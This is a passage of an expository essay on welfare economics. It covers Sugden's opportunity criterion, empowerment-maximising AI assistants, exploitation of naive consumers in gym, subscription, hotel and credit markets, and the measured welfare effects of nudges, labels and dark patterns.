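Schubert proposes judging institutions by whether they let people try out and learn new preferences. To test this, Sugden imagines choosing between a supermarket that stocks everything you normally buy and a niche shop full of products you have never tried. The niche shop offers more to learn, but most people would do their weekly shopping at the supermarket. Learning may also matter, but it is probably no substitute for being able to get what you want.

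The comparison also shows that opportunity is hard to measure, because each shop stocks things the other lacks. Similarly, if one app offers sessions of 30 or 60 minutes and another offers 60 or 120, neither set of options contains the other. Counting options doesn't help, since an app could offer 21 session lengths, one for each minute from 100 to 120, without offering a short one. Someone has to judge which options matter, and the criterion was supposed to make that unnecessary. In *Opportunity as mutual advantage* (2010), Sugden himself argues that measures based on the contents of a person's opportunity set don't capture the open-ended side of opportunity.

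Thoma doubts that the criterion is more helpful than P*, since both leave gaps. She also argues that Sugden's critique of purified preferences doesn't force economists to stop ranking the options themselves. They could treat Ana's interests as her basic desires, such as those for rest and entertainment, and leave two evenings unranked when no single way of weighing these desires is correct. Sugden answers that what matters to Ana may depend on the moment as much as her choices do.

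### Assistants that increase a person's control

Designers of AI assistants face a version of the same problem, because a person's behavior doesn't reveal her goals without further assumptions. One response is to train an assistant to increase the person's *empowerment*, meaning the influence of her actions on what happens later. Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020), in *AvE*, trained assistants in this way without giving them any information about the person's goal. Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, extended the approach to more complex settings. Their assistant maximizes

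$$\mathcal{E}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\, I(a_t;\,s^+\mid s_t)\right],$$

where a_t is the person's action at time t, s_t is the current state of the world, s⁺ is a later state, and γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. The *mutual information* I measures how much knowing her action reduces uncertainty about the later state. It is high when different actions lead to different futures and she does in fact vary her actions.

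The main theorem connects this objective to what people want. Let J be the reward that the person achieves on average, and let κ measure how reliably she picks better actions over worse ones. Then, for γ close enough to 1,

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}}\;\le\;\frac{\kappa}{e}\,J,$$

where e is the constant 2.718…. Raising her empowerment therefore raises a guaranteed minimum for J. The proof requires that every state be reachable and that the person pursue a single reward function, though with some random error. It also averages over a very wide range of possible reward functions, all equally likely. The assistant can do without coherent preferences, but the guarantee cannot, and an average over all possible goals may say little about Ana's.

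Myers and colleagues tested the assistant with simulated people. In one layout of Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, it helped its partner score 91 points. The partner scored 39 with an assistant that inferred the partner's reward and 69 with one that acted at random.

A simplified version of Ana's evening, with one decision a night, shows how this objective differs from the opportunity criterion. Earlier researchers defined empowerment as the most information a person's actions could carry about the outcome. With three session lengths and a working stop button, Ana's empowerment is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, whether or not autoplay is on, so she loses nothing from autoplay by this measure or by Sugden's.

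Myers and colleagues instead use her actual behavior. If she watches for each length equally often without autoplay, the figure is again 1.58 bits. If autoplay leads her to watch for 120 minutes on 90% of evenings, with the rest split equally between the other lengths, it falls to 0.57 bits. But a reminder that got her to stop at 30 minutes on 90% of evenings would lower it by the same amount, because the measure depends on how predictable she has become, not on whether she is better off.

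The objection about commitment applies here too. Myers and colleagues acknowledge that having a child leaves a family with fewer vacation choices, and that nobody wants an assistant that prevents families from having children.

In *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025) adapted the idea to assistants that suggest computer code. They reason that programmers exert little control by typing predictable text, so the assistant should write that text and stop where the programmer has a decision to make. During training, a language model estimates how likely each continuation of a program is, and the assistant learns to produce the longest one whose probability stays above a threshold. In a double-blind study with 18 programmers, 78% said they would enjoy using this assistant more than an untrained one limited to short suggestions. Participants accepted 8.1% of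 its suggestions, compared with 6.2% of the other assistant's. The study was small and used only contest-style problems.

Ellis and colleagues suggest that future assistants could also take an action automatically when the person would predictably take it. That is reasonable for finishing a line of code, but it would also justify autoplay. By that rule, if Ana nearly always watches the next episode, the assistant should start it for her. But her behavior may be predictable because she is sure of what she wants, or because she finds it hard to stop.

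Giving one person more control can also take it from others. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, simulated an assistant that helps one user in a space shared with a bystander. The bystander lost control in 27% to 96% of the environments they generated, depending strongly on the assistant's objective and abilities. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) proposes an objective that combines the power of everyone affected, now and later, and takes fairness between them into account. It uses possible goals, so the assistant doesn't need to learn people's actual ones. But the designers still need a model of how people would act on each goal, and they must choose which goals to include.

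## Harm to naive consumers in models of firms

Behavioral industrial organization studies how firms respond to their customers' mistakes. In its models, a contract *exploits* a buyer if it looks better to her than it turns out to be, because she misjudges her own future behavior or the terms. Economists call this misjudgment *naivete*. Someone who joins a gym expecting to go twice a week but goes only once is naive, and so is a hotel guest who overlooks the parking charge.

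In these models, a contract's value to the buyer is measured by her debiased preferences. If she misjudges a price, these are her own preferences with correct beliefs. If she misjudges her self-control, her present bias is usually removed as well, so the result also depends on using her long-run preferences to measure welfare. A disappointed buyer may still be better off than if she had never signed, so the size of the harm depends on what she would have chosen or paid with correct beliefs.

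### Contracts for people who overestimate themselves

Exercise takes effort now and pays off later. DellaVigna and Malmendier (2006), in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, build on their own earlier model of how a firm would price such a good. A customer pays a fixed fee and a charge p for each visit. A visit brings a later benefit b and takes effort c, which varies from day to day. If her present bias is β, then (leaving out ordinary discounting) she goes when

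$$c\le \beta b-p .$$

But when she signs, she believes her bias will be β̂, so she expects to go whenever c ≤ β̂b − p. Economists call her *sophisticated* if β̂ equals β and *naive* if β̂ is higher.

DellaVigna and Malmendier find that when customers overestimate their self-control, a firm profits most from a contract that charges less for a visit than the visit costs the firm, renews automatically, and is slightly burdensome to cancel. They found similar contracts around Boston, where 87 of the 97 health clubs they surveyed offered a monthly contract that had no charge per visit and renewed until the member cancelled.

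An example with invented numbers shows why. A gym member has 20 chances a month to exercise. Each visit brings the member later health benefits worth 8 dollars and costs the gym 4 dollars to provide. The effort of a visit feels like losing between 0 and 8 dollars, with every amount equally likely. Let β be ½. The gym then earns most by making visits free, whether the member is sophisticated or completely naive (β̂ = 1).

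| Per month | Sophisticated member | Naive member |
|---|---|---|
| Visits she expects to make | 10 | 20 |
| Visits she makes | 10 | 10 |
| Highest fee she accepts | $60 | $80 |
| Value of her visits, without present bias | $60 | $60 |

The sophisticated member wants free visits because she knows a charge would keep her at home. The naive member pays for ten visits she will never make. A gym without competitors could charge her 80 dollars, so she would lose 20 dollars a month. If competition pushed the fee down to the gym's cost of 40 dollars, she would gain 20 dollars a month, even though she would go half as often as she expected.

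These judgments use the long-run criterion. The same ten visits are worth only 20 dollars by the impatient preferences she has at the gym door, so even the competitive fee is too high.

### What gym members did

DellaVigna and Malmendier tested these ideas with records from three health clubs in New England, which logged the contracts and daily visits of 7,752 members between 1997 and 2001. In the two more expensive clubs, anyone could buy ten visits for 100 dollars. Members without a subsidy who took the monthly contract paid about 75 dollars a month in their first six months and visited 4.4 times a month, or 17.27 dollars a visit. About 80% of them would have saved money by paying per visit.

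Monthly gym members spent an average of 1,423 dollars over their whole membership, 614 dollars more than the same visits would have cost with passes. Members who started on an annual contract lost nothing on average, mainly because their contract ended unless they renewed it. Monthly members waited an average of 2.31 full months after their last visit before their contract ended, which cost them 187 dollars. They were also 17% more likely than annual members to be enrolled after 14 months, even though they had paid extra for the option to cancel.

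Naivete explains this pattern well. With β at 0.7, a naive member who keeps planning to cancel soon would delay for more than 60 days, roughly as the real members did. A sophisticated member with a similar bias would cancel within a couple of weeks. There is less direct evidence about beliefs. The researchers asked 48 health club users in a Californian shopping mall how often they expected to go in the following month. The average answer was 9.5 visits, while members of the New England clubs averaged 4.17, but these were different people. Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019), in *Who Chooses Commitment?*, later ran a gym experiment with 1,248 participants to estimate, in one group, both the self-control problems people have and those they think they have.

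Pressure from sales staff could also explain many of the results, as DellaVigna and Malmendier acknowledge. Ignorance of the pay-per-visit option is a less likely explanation. One health insurer told its members that they could either get 20% off the clubs' flat-rate contracts or pay $6 a visit, and those who chose the monthly contract still paid $10.31 a visit.

The 614 dollars measures money, not well-being, because the calculation holds the number of visits fixed. People with present bias might exercise less if each visit cost 10 dollars, and the lost exercise would offset some of the saving. When the researchers asked the people in the mall to assume five visits a month, 18 of the 48 still preferred a monthly contract at 70 dollars to passes that would have cost 50 dollars in total. Some may have wanted the commitment, in which case the extra 20 dollars bought something they valued.

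### Subscriptions that outlast their use

Many other firms now sell contracts that renew until the customer cancels. If payment counts as choice, every renewal is evidence that the customer still wants the service. Einav, Klopack and Mahoney (2025), in *Selling Subscriptions*, tested this using cases where a bank replaced a customer's payment card. The old card number stops working, so the customer has to renew actively or the subscription lapses.

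Using data from a large payment card network, Einav and colleagues found that cancellation rates for all ten services they studied were much higher in months when subscribers' cards were replaced. From this increase, they estimated how many subscribers would have left earlier if staying had always required a decision. They conclude that obstacles to cancelling roughly double sellers' revenue on average, given the same initial subscribers. In a 2023 version of the paper, they estimated that inattention raises revenue by between 14% and more than 200%, depending on the service. They also found more inattention among people who took cash advances on their cards, and they treat taking cash advances as a sign of low financial sophistication.

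In their models, people may fail to cancel because they don't notice the charge or because they put off cancelling. Suppose Ana loses interest in an app that costs 12 dollars a month. If she has a 20% chance each month of noticing the charge before she pays, she makes four unwanted payments on average, or 48 dollars. She may instead notice immediately but put off the tedious phone call to cancel for four months, which also costs her 48 dollars. A reminder would help only in the first case, and easier cancellation would help mainly in the second.

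In *Discussion: Selling Subscriptions*, his conference slides on the study, the economist Avner Strulov-Shlain agreed that much of the revenue comes from people who would rather not be customers. He thought it unclear how bad this is, because that depends on why they don't cancel. Some people who were content to keep paying may also let a service lapse because they can't be bothered to type in a new card number, in which case the estimates would overstate how many payments were unwanted.

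Doubled revenue doesn't necessarily mean doubled harm. Einav and colleagues hold the initial subscribers fixed, but people who expect to forget to cancel may not sign up. Firms that expect revenue from forgetful customers may also compete for them with cheap trials, in which case those customers' later payments subsidize the people who cancel on time.

### Hidden charges in a competitive market

*Shrouded Attributes, Consumer Myopia, and Information Suppression in Competitive Markets* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2006) shows why competition can fail to end such practices, even though an honest firm might be expected to expose its rivals and win their customers. If every customer reasoned carefully, hiding the price of an add-on would be pointless, because customers would infer that it was high. But some customers don't think about add-ons at all when they compare firms.

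Suppose a hotel room costs 100 dollars to provide. Extras such as parking and phone calls cost the hotel nothing, and it sells them for 30 dollars, the most it can charge. Half of the guests are naive and compare only room prices. The others know about the extras and avoid them, for instance by taking a taxi instead of a rental car, which takes effort they would pay 10 dollars to be spared. Hotels collect an average of 15 dollars per guest from extras, so competition pushes the room price down to 85 dollars.

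| | Room | Extras | Effort | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive guest | 85 | 30 | 0 | 115 |
| Informed guest | 85 | 0 | 10 | 95 |
| Any guest at a transparent hotel | 100 | 0 | 0 | 100 |

A transparent hotel that charges 100 dollars for everything attracts no guests. Naive guests choose its rivals because they see only the rivals' advertised price of 85 dollars. If the hotel advertises its rivals' hidden charges, the guests who learn about them are still better off at the rivals, where their stay now costs them 95 dollars. No firm can profit from teaching customers to avoid hidden charges, even though the customers benefit, a problem Gabaix and Laibson call the *curse of debiasing*.

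The hotels make no profit from the arrangement. Each naive guest pays 15 dollars more than the stay costs to provide. Competition passes this money to an informed guest as a 15-dollar discount, but 10 dollars of it is wasted on avoiding the extras, so the informed guest gains only 5. A regulator looking for excess profits would find none, although naive guests pay 15 dollars more than they would in a transparent market.

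In general, let α be the share of naive customers, p̂ the add-on price and e the effort of avoiding it. Hidden prices can survive perfect competition when

$$\alpha\,\hat p>e .$$

The left side is the discount an informed customer enjoys, and the right side is her cost of avoiding the extras. In the example, hiding can last while more than a third of guests are naive. If a public campaign cut the naive share from 50% to 40%, the room price would rise to 88 dollars. People who learned from the campaign would save 17 dollars, but those still naive would pay 118, and those who had always known about the extras would bear 98. Average waste would rise from 5 to 6 dollars a guest, because more people would be avoiding extras that cost nothing to provide. If the naive share fell below a third, hotels could advertise rooms at 90 dollars with extras at 10, and everyone would pay 100.

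The claim of harm here rests on modest assumptions, because an analyst need not judge what a naive guest ought to enjoy in order to find out whether she knew the full price.

The evidence that people overlook such prices is fairly strong, though it doesn't show how much they lose. Gabaix and Laibson cite a survey in which only 3% of printer owners said they knew the cost of printing when they bought the printer, and a British survey in which about half of respondents knew nothing about their bank's charges for common services. Customers learn, and their bank fees tend to fall the longer they hold an account, but new customers keep arriving and banks can invent new fees. The model may understate the harm, since everyone in it would buy the basic product anyway. Someone who buys a 50-dollar printer without knowing that the ink will cost ten times as much might have been better off with no printer.

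### Loans that punish delay

In the hotel example, the naive guest's only mistake is about a price. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2010), in *Exploiting Naivete about Self-Control in the Credit Market*, study borrowers who know all the terms of a loan but underestimate their present bias. Competing lenders offer them cheap credit that they must repay quickly, with large penalties for delay. Many credit cards and subprime mortgages had such terms. Naive borrowers borrow too much, fall behind and pay the penalties. In the 2008 version of the paper, Heidhues and Kőszegi describe how the amount owed jumps after even a small delay.

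The mechanism works even if borrowers only slightly underestimate their own present bias. Suppose a contract lets a borrower repay 100 dollars next month, or nothing next month and 142 dollars the month after. Her present bias is β = 0.7, and we ignore ordinary interest. When the payment falls due, paying 142 dollars a month later feels like paying 0.7 × 142 = 99.40, which is less than 100, so she delays. If she believes her β is 0.71, she expects the later payment to feel like 100.82 and so expects to pay on time. An error of 0.01 leads her to repay 42 dollars more than she planned. A borrower who knew her β was 0.7 would foresee the delay and treat the loan as one that costs 142 dollars.

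Competition doesn't remove the problem. Lenders who expect to collect 142 dollars from a borrower who expects to repay only 100 can attract her by lending more than 100, and perfect competition would raise the loan to 142. The larger loan fully offsets the penalty in cash. But because credit seems so cheap to her, she borrows more than she would if she knew when and how much she would repay. Heidhues and Kőszegi find that borrowers in their model suffer large welfare losses even though lenders compete, and that banning large penalties can make borrowers better off.

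An analyst can fault a naive borrower's decisions to borrow and to delay repayment for different reasons. She wrongly predicted her own behavior when she took the loan, so the analyst can show that she borrowed too much just by comparing her choice with the one she would have made with correct beliefs. When she delays repayment, she knows exactly what she will owe, so delaying is a mistake only by the long-run criterion.

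Some evidence from payday loans fits the model. Heidhues and Kőszegi cite Skiba and Tobacman's finding that most payday borrowers eventually default on a loan, but only after paying a great deal to keep it going. Borrowers who expected to default would have done better to stop paying sooner, and Skiba and Tobacman could account for the delay only by assuming that borrowers were partly naive about their present bias.

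The standard becomes harder to apply when the product changes what the buyer wants. Triviza (2024), in *Optimal pricing scheme for addictive goods*, models customers who don't realize that consuming something now will make them want more of it later. The most profitable contract for them charges a fixed fee, then prices the first few units below cost and later units above cost, which Triviza calls "bargain then rip-off". Ana, for example, might never start a drama series if she knew how much she would come to want the later episodes, which cost extra. Once she has watched the cheap ones, she may understand the price of the next and want it anyway. Correcting her error about her future tastes doesn't settle whether to measure the harm by her old tastes or her new ones.

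### Offers that depend on naivete

In the models so far, every customer faces the same offer. Heidhues and Kőszegi (2017), in *Naïveté-Based Discrimination*, study firms that have outside information about who is naive and can make different offers to different people. Price discrimination based on tastes can sometimes benefit everyone. They find that discrimination based on naivete never does, and that its effect on total welfare depends on whether exploitation distorts trade with naive customers or with sophisticated ones.

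In the hotel example, exploitation wastes only the effort of informed guests. If hotels could recognize naive guests, perhaps from their past purchases, competition for them would push their room price down to 70 dollars. Naive guests would then pay 100 dollars in total, including 30 for extras. Informed guests would lose their subsidy and also pay 100, for a room with free extras. Naive guests would gain 15 dollars, informed guests would lose 5, and nobody would waste any effort.

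However, a firm that knows a customer is naive is also more willing to waste resources on exploiting her. Suppose a hotel can spend 12 dollars per guest on a confusing booking process that gets naive guests to spend 50 dollars on extras instead of 30. If it can't tell its guests apart, the process brings in only 10 dollars more per guest on average, which is less than it costs. If the hotel can use the process on naive guests alone, it brings in 20 dollars more from each. Competition then sets their room price at 62 dollars, and they pay 112 in total. The average cost across both kinds of guest is 106 dollars, compared with 105 when hotels couldn't tell them apart.

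### Platforms that learn what looks better than it is

*A Model of Behavioral Manipulation* (Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues, 2023) studies a platform that repeatedly offers a user one of several products whose quality she learns only slowly. Some products are *glossy*, meaning their features make them seem better than they are for a while. A platform with AI tools can learn which products are glossy by observing many similar users, before any one user finds out.

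*A model of behavioral manipulation*, a plain-language summary of the work, stresses that a platform can use the same information either to help users or to manipulate them. Which it does depends on how long the gloss lasts. In a much simplified example, a platform has two apps. The good one is worth 10 dollars a month, but users are cautious and pay only 8 dollars a month. The bad one is worth nothing, but users pay 9 dollars a month while the gloss lasts and then cancel. Over a year, the platform earns 96 dollars from a user of the good app, and 9 dollars for each month of gloss from a user of the bad one.

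| User's average gain over a year | Gloss lasts two months | Gloss lasts all year |
|---|---|---|
| Platform can't tell the apps apart and picks at random | +$3 | −$42 |
| Platform can tell them apart | +$24 | −$108 |

If the gloss wears off quickly, the platform earns more from the good app, so its knowledge helps the user. If the gloss lasts, the platform earns 108 dollars from the bad app and recommends that instead. Acemoglu and colleagues prove the corresponding result for their full model, and kept it in the 2025 journal version, *When Big Data Enables Behavioral Manipulation*. They also find in that version that a platform with more products can manipulate users more, by showing them more glossy products of low quality. For example, if each product has a 10% chance of being both poor and lastingly glossy, a platform with five products has at least one such product 41% of the time,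 and a platform with 50 almost always does. The opportunity criterion would count the larger catalog as an improvement.

The model measures users' welfare by what they would think of a product if they knew its quality, which requires specifying what correct beliefs would be but not taking a view about self-control. It applies directly to Ana's teasers if they make dull videos look exciting. It doesn't cover the autoplay countdown, which can keep her watching even when she knows how good the next episode is. The model also assumes a product has a true quality apart from its presentation. A misleading trailer fits that assumption, but attractive design may not, because it may be part of what people enjoy about an app.

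## The measured welfare effects of nudges and sludge

Firms shape people's choices, and so do public agencies, utilities and employers, usually with the stated aim of helping. Their tools include *nudges*, such as defaults, reminders and warning labels, which leave every option open and prices much the same. Researchers often call a nudge successful if it moves average behavior in the intended direction, but that doesn't show that anyone is better off.

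Suppose a letter about energy use leads a household to cut its gas use from 10 units a month to 8, the same cut it would make if the price rose by 2 dollars a unit. Perhaps the household had thought gas was 2 dollars a unit cheaper than it is, and the letter corrected the mistake. The household had been losing an average of 1 dollar on each of the last two units, so it gains 2 dollars by cutting them. Or perhaps the household knew the price all along, and the letter makes it feel 2 dollars' worth of guilt for every unit it burns. It gives up warmth worth 2 dollars more than the money it saves, and feels 16 dollars' worth of guilt about the 8 units it still uses. Gas use falls by the same amount in both cases, but the household gains 2 dollars in the first and loses 18 in the second.

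Allcott and Kessler's *The Welfare Effects of Nudges* (2016) includes both effects in its model. It cites the economist Edward Glaeser's argument that many nudges are essentially emotional taxes, which make people feel worse without raising revenue.

Economists tell these cases apart in two main ways. They can measure what people would pay to keep or remove the nudge, or they can estimate in money how far choices depart from a benchmark with and without it. The lightbulb study used the second method, with informed choices as the benchmark.

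### What households would pay for energy reports

Home energy reports are one-page letters that compare a household's energy use with its neighbors' and offer tips on saving energy. By mid-2015 the leading provider was sending them to 15 million households. Allcott and Kessler studied a program for about 10,000 natural gas customers of a utility in upstate New York. The customers received reports over the winter of 2014–15 and then made a series of choices between another winter of reports with a check and a different check alone. For example, a household that prefers the reports with a $9 check to a $10 check alone values the reports at a dollar or more. Households could also give up money to stop the reports. The utility acted on their choices.

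The average household would pay just under 3 dollars for a second winter of reports, but 34% of households valued them at zero or less, even though they were free. One household in five would pay at least 9 dollars, according to *The Welfare Effects of Behavioral Energy Conservation in the United States*, a summary from J-PAL, a research network that helped fund the study.

The average payment was about 54% of what the reports saved households on their bills. Allcott and Kessler attribute the other 46% to the burdens of saving energy, such as time, colder rooms, unease and money spent on insulation. Evaluations of these programs usually leave out these burdens and compare only the cost of running the programs with the value of the energy saved. After counting the burdens, the cost of the letters and the reduction in pollution, Allcott and Kessler estimated that the second winter's reports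 raised welfare by 49 cents per household. The usual method would have overstated the gain by a factor of six. In the 2019 journal version, they reduced this factor to 3.7 and estimated that the overstatement might amount to 620 million dollars overall. They also found that sending reports only to the households predicted to benefit most would double the gain.

The welfare standard here is revealed preference, applied to households' choices about the nudge itself. Bernheim and Rangel's test for distinguishing frames from objects of choice supports this use, because a report arrives in the same form whether the household or a planner chooses it. After a winter of receiving reports, the households also knew what they were choosing.

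In other settings, the amount someone would pay for a nudge can depend on when she is asked. Take a reminder that gets Ana to stop watching at 30 minutes instead of 60. With the earlier numbers, it is worth +1 unit to her in the morning, when she would pay for it, and −1 in the evening, when she would pay to remove it. The energy study largely avoids this problem because households were asked at the end of one winter about reports for the next, so both the savings and the cold rooms were months away. Present bias would make them discount both, which could reduce the amount they would pay but wouldn't make a net benefit look like a net loss. If the long-run criterion is right, the reports may therefore be worth more than the estimate, but the households that wanted to stop them still had a reason to.

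Correcting households' beliefs about savings could change the result more. Households that expected future reports to save them more money also offered more for them, so any household that misjudged the savings would have offered too much or too little.

### Pride, shame and calorie counts

An average payment can hide large gains and losses, especially when a nudge compares people with one another. *Measuring the Welfare Effects of Shame and Pride* (Butera, Metcalfe and colleagues, 2022) puts money values on how people feel when others learn how much they have exercised or done for charity. Public recognition encouraged the desired behavior in all the experiments. High performers gained significantly from it, and low performers lost significantly. A later *Replication Report* reproduced the results of one experiment, which used a real-effort task, and found only minor problems.

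Whether such a scheme does good overall depends on how pride and shame add up. Suppose a gym posts the monthly visits of three members, who go 2, 6 and 10 times. If each visit above or below the average of 6 brings a dollar's worth of pride or shame, the feelings cancel out. If each visit below the average instead brings two dollars' worth of shame, the members are worse off by 4 dollars in total, before counting any benefit from extra exercise.

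The long-run criterion could reverse that result. The gym member in the earlier example stays at home when a visit would feel like losing more than 4 dollars, although each visit brings her 8 dollars of later health benefits. An extra visit can therefore be worth up to a net 4 dollars by her long-run preferences. If the posted list gets each of the three members to make two such visits, the benefit could easily exceed the shame. An analyst who accepts the members' impatience as part of their preferences would not count this benefit.

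Measuring shame through choices is also difficult because asking to stay off the list may itself be embarrassing. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) argue that revealed preference has fundamental difficulties when the act of choosing brings guilt, pride or anxiety. They respond by redefining what people choose between. The same problem arises with the man who splits a prize to avoid guilt.

Calorie counts on menus, which became mandatory across the United States in 2018, also affect people unequally. In *Welfare effects of nudges*, Thunström (2019) found that seeing the counts in a hypothetical restaurant meal made people with little self-control over eating feel worse and people with more self-control feel better. An earlier version of the study, *Incidence of an Emotional Tax*, also reported that people with less self-control may cut back less on high-calorie meals. Those with less self-control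 put a negative short-term value on the counts, although the average value across all participants was positive.

These values cover only the short term. By the long-run criterion, a diner who dislikes the calorie count but orders a lighter meal might still be better off. But the people most upset by the counts also seem to change their orders least, so later health benefits may not make up for their discomfort. That discomfort may pass quickly, though. *Facing it* (2021) used software to read people's facial expressions as they decided whether to take a snack. Calorie information changed the emotions people showed while choosing, in ways that depended on how health-conscious they were, but it had no effect on their emotions during the film clips they watched afterwards.

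### Why the average effect misleads

The second method measures mistakes in money, and it shows that a nudge can do harm even when it moves the average person the right way and upsets nobody. Suppose a person buys one unit less of a good for every dollar added to its price, and a bias makes her overvalue each unit by b dollars. She then buys b units too many. The first of these is worth almost what she pays for it and the last is worth b dollars less, so she loses b/2 on average on each of b units, or

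$$\frac{b^2}{2}.$$

Because the loss grows with the square of the bias, correcting a large bias helps much more than correcting a small one. The table shows two people with biases of 0 and 4 dollars, and three nudges that lower what they would pay.

| Nudge | First person's bias | Second person's bias | Average bias | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4 | 2 | 8 |
| Lowers only the first by 2 | −2 | 4 | 1 | 10 |
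| Lowers only the second by 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Lowers both by 2 | −2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

A nudge that affects only one of the two people halves the average bias, whichever person it affects. The loss falls from 8 to 2 if the nudge affects the second person, but rises to 10 if it affects the first, who was making no mistake. A warning label could raise the loss in this way if people who already worry about their health study it and everyone else ignores it.

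Allcott, Cohen and colleagues (2022), in *When Do "Nudges" Increase Welfare?*, turn this reasoning into a formula for a whole market. Let δ be a buyer's bias toward a product plus the harm that her purchase does to others, and let τ be the change that the nudge makes in what she would pay. Bars mark averages. Leaving out firms' markups and people's feelings about the nudge, the change in welfare per consumer is roughly

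$$\Delta W\approx-\frac{s}{2}\left\{\rho\left[(\bar\delta+\bar\tau)^2-\bar\delta^2\right]+2\,\mathrm{Cov}(\delta,\tau)+\mathrm{Var}(\tau)\right\},$$

where s is the share of consumers who stop buying when the price rises by a dollar, and ρ is *pass-through*, the part of a tax that ends up in the price. The first term inside the braces covers the average effect, which is all that most evaluations measure. The covariance is negative, which is good for welfare, when the nudge discourages the most biased buyers most. The variance counts against any nudge that affects people unequally, since differences unrelated to their mistakes only add noise to their choices.

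The average effect matters less when pass-through is low. If supply is fixed, the price adjusts until people buy the same quantity as before, so the nudge can change only who buys. The average effect doesn't matter at all if the government already sets the best possible tax. In that case, a nudge that improves one person's judgment without affecting anyone else's can make the market as a whole work less well. Suppose two people both have a bias of 4 dollars, which a tax of 4 dollars corrects. If a nudge then removes one person's bias, no single tax suits them both, and even the best one, 2 dollars, leaves a total loss of 4.

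### Labels on cars and sugary drinks

Allcott and colleagues estimated these quantities in two experiments. In April 2021, car owners in an American survey panel chose between leasing a sedan that gets 23 miles per gallon and one that gets 30. They first stated what they would pay for each car if gas were free. The researchers subtracted each person's own fuel costs from that amount to find what the car should be worth to her by her own account, and they counted any departure from that value as bias. The leases were hypothetical, but participants earned more when their choices agreed with these values. Some then saw one of four fuel-economy labels and chose again. The analysis covers 1,267 people and excludes 822 who gave extreme answers.

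In the other experiment, 2,619 people recruited through Facebook ads chose between 12-packs of sugary drinks and sugar-free substitutes, and about a fifth of them received a pack they had chosen. The experiment tested three labels: an enlarged nutrition panel, a stop-sign warning and a graphic warning. The researchers couldn't observe what each drink was really worth to a person, so they estimated bias from a nutrition quiz and from how strongly people agreed that they drank sugary drinks more often than they should.

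| | Less efficient car, per year | Sugary drinks, per 12-pack |
|---|---|---|
| Average bias toward the product | $135 | $2.56 |
| Harm to others | $50 | $1.22 |
| Average effect of labels on what people would pay | −$59 | −$0.43 |
| Standard deviation of that effect | $174 | $0.86 |
| Welfare effect of labels without a tax | −$0.07 | +$0.11 |
| The same, if labels had affected everyone equally | +$4.36 | +$0.18 |
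| Welfare effect of labels with the best tax | −$4.43 | −$0.07 |

The labels reduced demand for both cars and sugary drinks, as intended. But the effects of the car labels varied widely, with no clear relation to people's mistakes, and this variation cancelled out a gain of over $4 a year. The drink labels had weaker effects on the people with the largest estimated bias. People who said they "definitely" drank too many sugary drinks responded to the graphic warning just over a third as strongly as everyone else.

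The graphic warning reduced demand more than the nutrition panel did, but the researchers estimated that it did less for welfare. People also disliked it. When asked to imagine receiving a pack of sugary drinks, the average participant would pay about a dollar to have it without the graphic warning and about 2 dollars to have it with the nutrition panel. The welfare figures in the table exclude these feelings. Including them would turn the graphic warning into a large loss and the nutrition panel into a large gain. An agency that picked the label with the biggest effect on behavior would therefore pick the wrong one.

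The car experiment doesn't establish whether fuel-economy labels do good or harm. The covariance between bias and the labels' effects is so uncertain that changing it by one standard error would move the welfare estimate by about 13 dollars a year in either direction. The benchmark, however, is among the least controversial available, because it corrects only how people take account of their own fuel costs and uses the values they supplied for everything else. Even Sugden might accept it for buyers who agree that they forget about gas costs.

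The estimate for drinks depends much more on the choice of standard. In the researchers' figures, gaps in nutrition knowledge account for about 70 cents of the average bias and weak self-control for about $1.80. An analyst who corrects beliefs but treats a craving as a genuine preference would drop the $1.80. The gain without a tax would then fall from 11 cents a pack to about 3, if the labels' effects were unrelated to what people know about nutrition. Bernheim and Rangel's relation P* does not rank the two drinks for anyone who picks the sugary one without a label and the other one with it, unless the analyst excludes one of those choices.

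The researchers don't expect their exact figures to hold in shops, where labels compete with many distractions. But they think the spread of effects will matter outside the experiment too, since it is hard to see why a simplified setting would exaggerate it.

### Designs that make refusal harder

Sludge on websites often takes the form of *dark patterns*. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2019) defines these as interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse users, make it hard for them to express their preferences, or manipulate them into certain actions. In the main experiment, the researchers told a representative sample of American adults that they had a subscription to an identity-theft protection plan, and varied what they had to do to decline it. Participants believed their own money was at stake, but the researchers never charged them and explained the deception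 afterwards.

The University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* reports that mild dark patterns more than doubled the share of people who kept the plan, and aggressive ones more than quadrupled it. If the aggressive design deterred no one who would otherwise have accepted, at least three-quarters of the subscribers in that group accepted only because of the design.

That is still a change in behavior, and it shows harm only if the control group's choices are the better guide to people's interests. Two of the study's other findings support that assumption. Hidden information and trick questions were among the most effective techniques, and both work by leaving people mistaken about what they are agreeing to. The plan's price also made little difference when dark patterns were present, although people weighing its benefits against its cost should have refused more often when it cost more.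 This is the kind of evidence of misperception that Bernheim and Rangel require for pruning.

Obstruction also worked well, but it is different because people can fully understand that they face six more screens. The opportunity criterion gives the clearer answer here, as it did for the 40-minute phone call.

Counting only the people who give in also understates the harm from obstruction. Suppose 100 subscribers want to leave a plan that costs 12 dollars and is worth nothing to them. Canceling takes time that half of them value at 10 dollars and the other half at 15 dollars. Fifty people cancel and lose 10 dollars' worth of time each, while fifty stay and lose 12 dollars each. The unwanted payments total 600 dollars, but the subscribers lose 1,100 dollars in all. The company receives the payments, but nobody gains from the 500 dollars' worth of lost time.

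More recent experiments extend the evidence to shopping, though they measure behavior, not welfare. In *Dark patterns in online shopping*, Sin, Harris and colleagues (2022) found that every dark pattern they tested made people more impulsive about buying a product in a hypothetical online shop. Kugler, Strahilevitz and colleagues note in *Can Consumers Protect Themselves Against Privacy Dark Patterns?* that skeptics of regulation argue motivated consumers can protect themselves. That argument is more plausible for a single purchase than for a subscription, given the inertia seen in the card-replacement records.

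### Cancellation rules and the Amazon Prime case

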